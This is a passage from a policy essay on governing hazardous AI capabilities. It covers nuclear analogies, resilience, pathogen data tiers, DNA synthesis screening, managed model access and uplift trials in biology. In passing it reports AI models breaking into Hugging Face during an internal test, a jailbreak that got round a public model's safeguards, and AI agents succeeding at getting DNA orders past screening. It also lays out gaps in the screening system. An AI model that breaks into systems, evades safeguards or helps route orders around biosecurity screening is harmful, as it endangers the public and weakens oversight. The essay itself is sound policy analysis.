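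Much of Patel's argument is about what officials would do with broader powers. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague enough for a would-be despot to use against a model that criticises tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. The Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic under two laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, one to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware and the other to keep factories running during the Korean War. Patel expects a law designed for AI to tempt officials even more.

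Patel adds that the Pentagon could have hired one of Anthropic's competitors. He agrees that a private company should not be the only organisation able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers if its lead might let it take over the world. However, he expects many companies to stay competitive, and he identifies this as the crux of his disagreement with people like Thompson.

Patel's opponents can also use the history he relies on. Governments did more than ban particular uses of nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material under government control but left ordinary factories in private hands. Someone who accepts the industrial comparison could ask for similar treatment of the few AI capabilities that resemble weapons. Smith uses the example of a privately owned tank to make much the same point, that a state can allow an industry to operate without permitting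 everything it makes.

A ban on uses also works mainly through fear of punishment. Mass murder was already illegal when Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo. In the earlier worked example, such a ban might lower *p*, the chance that an able person attacks, but it would not reduce *N*, the number of able people. *N* would grow quickly under Patel's own forecast, since he expects almost anyone to be able to train a model as good as today's best within 12 months. His argument is much stronger against a state takeover of AI companies than against limits on a particular capability.

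### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the effort should go into preparing society for misuse. The aim is resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society is less likely to be damaged by a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, and it limits the damage that does occur.

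"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning to trick a company's employees into revealing passwords might use AI to search social media for suitable targets and then to write a persuasive email to each. Neither task is malicious by itself, and only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would avoid helping the attacker but would also frustrate honest marketers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack later on, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

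Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates new dangers. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. A society that relied on keeping models scarce would be very vulnerable if a model's weights leaked or someone found a much cheaper way to train one.

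*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two authors, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government powers. It puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To hold back a capability for longer, governments would need to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and each new technology with dangerous uses would bring new demands. Nuclear nonproliferation was hugely expensive, but governments did not have to rebuild it every few years.

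Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence comes from tools that search software for flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale people cannot match. Anyone can download them, and they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in hacking were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

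The Stimson Center makes the same case about Anthropic's Mythos. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best models by six to nine months, so it expects a freely available equivalent within a year. It also complains that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency for 2027 while working to restrict access to Mythos. The proposed cut shows that the government was neglecting defence, but it doesn't show that the restriction was the cause. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

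Supporters of restriction can reply that it gives defenders time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this, saying that government evaluations before a model's release could give defenders longer to prepare and that limits on access might help in the short run. They also concede that resilience requires Congress to pass and fund laws and many agencies to cooperate, none of which the US government does well. Nine months is worth little unless defenders use it to repair software. Lawfare drew a similar lesson after officials lifted restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of June 2026, urging the government to use the interval to hire technical staff and build resilience before the next dangerous capability arrived. The two sides disagree more sharply about restrictions meant to last.

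The two sides are closer on biology than they sound. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of DNA orders and tighter control of dangerous materials and equipment. These measures also limit possession, but of physical things instead of models, so they resemble nuclear controls more than guarding software would. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. That would be true only if AI gave an attacker little more help than a search engine does.

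### All-or-nothing thinking

In CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack respond to the one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI figures signed in May 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They say that comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack ignores how the understanding of nuclear danger later developed. They fear the comparison will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

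Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack suggest nuclear winter as a better comparison. In that scenario, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and harvests fail even in countries that were not bombed. They expect AI to do harm in a similarly indirect way, by disrupting systems that others depend on. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which are very different from engineered pathogens.

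The nuclear comparison can also encourage a race. President Trump and the US Department of Energy have repeatedly called AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. Altman used nuclear history to argue for inspectors, while the administration used it to argue for building faster, so a government cannot tell from the comparison alone which of them is right.

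Röhrlich warns that easy comparisons distort nuclear history as well. She considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Among critics of the nuclear model, Klyman and Piliero call nuclear governance a response to those bombings, and Horowitz and Kahn say it relied on a unique global consensus about the danger. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of a comparable AI disaster is a weaker reason for pessimism than these critics suppose.

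Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, gives the best defence of the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works and found that much of their use of nuclear history did not require AI to closely resemble a bomb. Some works borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and others look for policies that failed. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* treats the arms race as a warning that unrestrained competition will spread unsafe AI. Using nuclear history this way need not lead to all-or-nothing thinking. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's criticism applies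 better to slogans, which are what most of the public hears.

### Applying the objections to one dangerous skill

Some writers already apply the nuclear comparison to single skills. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), published nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, applies it to hacking.

The general-purpose objection is much weaker for specialised systems. Few people outside biology use a model trained on genomes, so restricting one would not hold back the wider economy. The objection still applies if a general-purpose model has the dangerous skill and the developer cannot remove it. Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI's value rises gradually also holds less well for some skills. A practical method for deriving the private keys of a widely used signature scheme would gain nearly all its value once it worked, because its owner could then forge signatures that nobody could tell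 from real ones. The value of help with engineering a pathogen rises more gradually, because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

Governing only narrow capabilities does not solve Klyman and Piliero's problem of separating peaceful systems from harmful ones, as the toxic-molecule test showed with a highly specialised model. Narrow capabilities may also be no easier to keep scarce. If a specialised model needs less computing power than a leading chatbot, more groups can train one, and controls on the largest data centres will not cover them.

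Patel's industrial comparison supports narrow controls, because he wants the law to single out the dangerous products of a technology and leave the rest alone. His distrust of vague powers also supports them, since a rule about models that can make a virus more transmissible gives an abusive official less discretion than a rule about catastrophic risk. But a skill such as finding software flaws is more like an explosives factory than a weapon. A government can license and inspect such a factory without owning it.

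The resilience argument is the strongest, although it applies better in some fields than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor would extend it even to narrow controls, since they count removing dual-use capabilities from a model as nonproliferation. They object that defenders lose the capability too. This matters most in hacking, where a company can use the same skill as an attacker to find a flaw and fix it. In biology, people cannot repair the human body like software, but they can control the materials an attacker needs. A code-breaker needs no such materials, so resilience in cryptography means replacing vulnerable codes, which does not protect messages that adversaries have already copied.

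Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their 2025 essay, so it does not address what an intelligence agency might do with a code-breaking model. Their concern about concentrated power still applies to the NSA's reported request, which would limit the research to very few people even if the public could still use chatbots.

Focusing on one skill makes it easier to avoid all-or-nothing thinking, because people can test a specific claim about what a model can do. Hatz finds that arms-control proposals for AI often target well-defined capabilities, partly because rivals could verify each other's compliance. Even so, the harm may not resemble that of a bomb. Breaking a signature scheme would destroy nothing by itself, but the damage would spread as banks, software companies and border officials lost trust in the signatures they rely on. That is closer to Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's nuclear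 winter.

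## The case for controlling the hazardous function and leaving the rest of AI alone

Even critics of the nuclear model support some restrictions. Patel would ban particular destructive uses of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor want tighter control of dangerous biological materials. Other writers have developed similar ideas into a middle position, in which regulators would identify the few functions that could contribute to mass harm, control those, and leave the rest of AI unrestricted.

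In biology, one hazardous function is predicting or generating more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) treat predicting a protein's structure, designing a gene and generating a hazardous organism as separate achievements. They want evaluators to focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm instead of treating every biological design as equally worrying.

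An attacker who wanted to use such a function would need a model that had learned it, access to that model, and a way to turn its designs into DNA. Governments and companies can put a control at each point, so no single control has to stop every attacker.

### Pathogen data

The earliest of these points is the training data for biological AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data is still relatively costly to produce and takes expertise. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what a model could learn from it.

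| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on how much a user can take |
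| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: which hosts they infect, how they cross between species, how well they survive in the environment and how they escape detection | Accredited users, who also need a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect people: how they spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity and resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
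| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes some variants worse than the known natural strains | Screening beforehand, inside a secure environment with further checks |

The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples of each level preliminary.

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. A project's lead researcher would classify its data before starting to collect it, and a committee familiar with the rules would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the US National Institutes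 of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and scientists have little or no chance to appeal.

In the secure environments for the top two levels, researchers send their code to the data. They never download the data, and only checked results can leave. Health researchers in England already work this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but similar systems have not yet been shown to work for large AI training runs. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment would also block the export of the weights.

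The scheme would have little effect on most biologists, since most data would stay at BDL-0. Officials would also lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak so that scientists could share results quickly. The scheme would be stricter than most US research rules in that it would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants.

Its main gap is that it governs only new data, not data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that, to acquire the most dangerous abilities, a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do as well as their genetic sequences. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, the levels will need revising. Leaving viral data out of training has weakened some models on viral tasks, though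 Chan and colleagues describe a study in which further training on 110 viruses restored a modest part of one model's ability.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. Laboratories have long ordered synthetic DNA online from specialist companies, and some now print it themselves on benchtop machines. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how and a physical organism. It adds that checking the orders they receive puts very little burden on AI developers, because the suppliers do the work.

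The supplier usually starts by comparing the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes guidance that also recommends keeping records whenever such material is transferred.

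DNA screening was voluntary for most of its history. Researchers made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and in the following years private organisations wrote screening software that DNA companies could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many of the companies now follow a common protocol. Gammack, an executive at one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the arrangement depends largely on trust. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may take customers from those that screen.

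The US government first attached screening to research money in April 2024, under a framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, explains how it works:

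1. A laboratory with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
2. The supplier verifies the customer and runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
3. The operator of that system reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.
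4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an adversary. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

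These penalties apply only through federal funding, so the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It also does not take full effect until October 2027. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

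Biologists who welcomed the November policy also found weaknesses in it, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected to the 50-nucleotide minimum because someone could buy shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for machines cover only new ones, while laboratories already have many older ones. She added that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work the policy gives it.

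Screening software is another weak point. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening programs missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests, and their makers issued fixes before the study was published, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The 2024 framework would have required suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to judge sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. On 2 October, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The November policy replaced the framework three weeks after the 13 October date.

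ChinaTalk warns that one lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone, and about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. This weakness isn't decisive, because screening can raise an alarm as well as block orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that accept some leakage. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers would find it hard to tell which suppliers were lax.

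Suppose, as a simplification, that exactly 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. A supplier picked at random then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of stopping it. An attacker who tries three suppliers gets at least one order through with probability

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

but at least one of the three flags the order with probability

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%

The attacker usually obtains the DNA but almost always triggers a report. That report can prevent an attack only if investigators act on it quickly enough, so mandatory reporting and record-keeping matter as much as the software. The calculation also holds only if the attacker cannot tell which suppliers are lax. An attacker who can tell will order from one of them and trigger no report.

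### Managed access to a model

Controls on data and DNA apply only to biology. To limit hacking, AI companies have tried restricting the capability inside the model. Under managed access, vetted users get the full capability and the public gets a version without it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were an early example of this approach. Fable, the public version, passed certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to another model, Opus 4.8 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). A student asking for help with an essay would therefore get answers from Fable, while someone looking for a way into a bank's network would get them from Opus 4.8.

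The arrangement failed its first political test within days, when the June export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that gave access to the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). If the government was right, which Anthropic disputed, the public already had access to the full capability.

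For almost three weeks, people could not use the model for anything because of a worry about hacking. The settlement again separated the hazardous function from the others. Officials first let selected organisations have Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted US organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had promised to address security risks proactively and to help the government develop standards for future models. Neither the government nor Anthropic has shown publicly how much harder Fable's safeguards became to get around, so the episode is better evidence that the two sides wanted this kind of arrangement than that it works.

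The companies have since continued this approach. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with different safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Customers began to receive Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

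OpenAI therefore treated its most dangerous model to date as safe to sell once it had restricted one function. A nuclear regulator would be unlikely to approve a reactor just because the operator said one of its functions was switched off. OpenAI defined the Critical level, ran the tests and chose the testers, and it can change any of these decisions. Competition gives it a reason to do so, much as it gives DNA suppliers a reason to skip screening.

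Supporters of managed access can reply that government supervision also has drawbacks. The June order was a private letter, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised doubts about whether export-control law covers access to a model. That same month, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Both cases, though, support a published rule more than they support leaving the decision to the companies.

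Managed access also covers only what customers do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the question of customer access arose. A policy that controls the hazardous function would have to apply inside the laboratory too.

### Laws limited to weapons-related capability

Few laws single out a dangerous capability and leave the rest of AI alone. The clearest US proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Unlike the November policy, it would cover every company selling to US customers, and auditors would check compliance partly by trying to get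 dangerous orders past the screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

Legislation would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, which a future president can revise. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

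Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the letter described screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which helped organise the letter. The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the bill regulates a different industry. The manufacturers' signatures are stronger evidence that the rules are workable, although manufacturers that already screen would also benefit if cheaper rivals had to do the same.

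Laws about AI models themselves tend to mention weapons inside broader rules. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess the risk that a model will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with offensive hacking, as well as the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines to include expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon. These laws require companies to look for a dangerous function and describe their precautions, without specifying who may have such a function.

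Other US measures restrict biological work without regulating AI models themselves. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-sciences research calls for monitoring AI dangers and treats some categories of experiment as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In October the Treasury proposed to bar Americans from certain transactions with foreigners who work on prohibited technologies. The proposal would cover export-controlled agents and toxins and new ones with similar effects, but also vaccines, biofuels, DNA sequencing and laboratory robots, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*.

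The Treasury's list shows how hard it may be to keep controls narrow. Its stated purpose, to deny certain countries military and intelligence advantages, is broader than preventing mass harm and can cover vaccines and biofuels. Bloomfield and colleagues try to prevent this broadening by asking for objective categories that leave little to local judgement. A rule that names virus families and measurements is harder to broaden than one about biotechnology in general, but someone has to keep updating it as the science changes.

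### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a more basic problem. OpenAI can refuse a request sent to its own servers, but nobody can impose that refusal on a model running on someone else's computer. Such models are already common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how freely people could obtain it, so developers were evidently not holding back the riskier ones. ChinaTalk adds that AI development in China relies more on open models, which makes safeguards inside the model harder to enforce there.

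Supporters of functional controls answer that the other controls still work after a model is public. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing which program designed it. Data controls may even make open release safer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers have less reason to keep a model closed if outsiders cannot get the measurements needed to retrain it for harmful purposes. This is a good answer for future biological models but a weaker one for those already in circulation, which can be retrained on data that is already public.

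Controls on training data and suppliers do not carry over to cryptanalysis. A model learns to attack ciphers from mathematics and decades of published research, and building the attack requires no supplier. The remaining options are controls on who may use the model and who may do the research. The NSA's reported request to two companies took the second approach and would have left their models' other functions alone. This is about as narrow as a functional control can be, but it depends on both companies' cooperation and would not bind a third that made the same discovery.

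## How much AI adds to the ability to engineer pathogens

Experiments can partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Researchers measure how much AI helps people, known as "uplift", by setting two groups the same tasks and giving one group an AI model and the other only the internet. So far, AI has helped novices a great deal with problems they could solve at a computer and much less with work in a laboratory. Most of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and few tested trained scientists.

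### Knowledge tests

The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though they answered questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%.

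Both scores look low because the test is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this type as listing four to ten statements per question, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing would be right at most one time in 16. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or an AI.

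In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Chan and colleagues tested AI agents on longer tasks that combine biology with programming. Every agent beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, getting orders past screening and automating laboratory work. In three laboratory runs, a robot following a model's script assembled DNA with the expected sequence. The scores leave out tasks that a model refused, so they measure what models can do rather than what a member of the public would get from them. Chan and colleagues warn that models may have seen similar questions in training, and that success on written tasks may not carry over to the laboratory.

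### Novices working at a computer

In early trials, AI helped people only a little. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 slightly improved their answers about creating a biological threat, but the improvement could have been due to chance. RAND, a US research institute, had people plan hypothetical biological attacks, and the plans made with AI were not significantly more viable than those made without it. Both studies, reviewed by Chan and colleagues, used models several generations older than today's.

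Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift with models from 2025. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI.

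The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could probably have got more help. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

The study was small and had some flaws. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online, and everyone knew whether they were supposed to have AI. These problems probably don't explain a fourfold difference, although a ratio can look large when the comparison group scores badly. The main limitation is that everything happened on a screen, and a novice who correctly answers questions about an experiment may still be unable to do it.

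A more recent study has the same limit. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, so it tested what Beam would add to the AI already available. It gives little evidence of what AI adds beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection concedes that the result was not statistically significant, that the trial covered a single pathogen and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

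### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

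The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants had to work out the procedures and choose the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

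The researchers had expected many more people to finish, planning for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore poor evidence that AI makes no difference, but better evidence against AI raising the success rate to 40%, because even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%.

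Other measurements suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The four main laboratory tasks included 22 tracked steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because it was not planned and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. It does suggest that mid-2025 models were unlikely to multiply the chance of success by more than about 2.6.

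As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

One explanation for the weak result is that novices lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers another. It examines a step that people can do entirely at a computer, choosing the right components and method for assembling DNA. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct components but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

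The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested correct and incorrect components together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original records. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. The true success rate for the manual work could still be lower than 41%, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

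Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, a new trial would probably find more uplift, but better advice on one step does not guarantee that more people will finish the whole sequence.

### Tacit knowledge

In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bioweapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from colleagues, and on an organisation in which specialists can combine what they know. If she is right, an AI that gives better written instructions leaves the main obstacles in place. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also treats a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, as often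 the main barrier for an untrained person.

Aum Shinrikyo is a common example of this problem, but it only partly supports the argument. A knowledgeable adviser could have told the cult that its anthrax strain was harmless without doing any laboratory work, so AI might have helped it avoid that mistake, even if not others.

Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

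| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Many people have these skills, since US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. They think an attacker may not need expert judgement, which is harder to acquire.

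The 2025 trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks, even though participants had a laboratory and supplies and, unlike an attacker, did not have to combine the steps into one continuous project.

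If basic skills are as common as Jia and colleagues say, AI adds little by teaching them. It would help more with people who can already work in a laboratory but lack specialised knowledge of viruses, an area where models score well. A trial limited to novices excludes these people.

AI may also supply some of the tacit knowledge. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs that models modestly helped with tasks that depend on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a system that uses smart glasses and robots to assist people as they work. A robot can replace some manual skill, but someone still has to obtain and maintain the robot. Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* say an attacker would need equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group.

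*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) claims that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Its evidence includes a model's guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, which challenges the idea that the necessary knowledge cannot be put into words. The evidence does not show how many novices could follow the guidance successfully, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that none of the evidence it reviews, including this paper, demonstrates weapons development from start to finish.

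### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Most uplift studies concern known pathogens, but specialised models might also make it possible to design new ones. The closest published result involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes, to write complete phage genomes. The team tested roughly 300 designs. Sixteen of them, or about one in 20, produced phages that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

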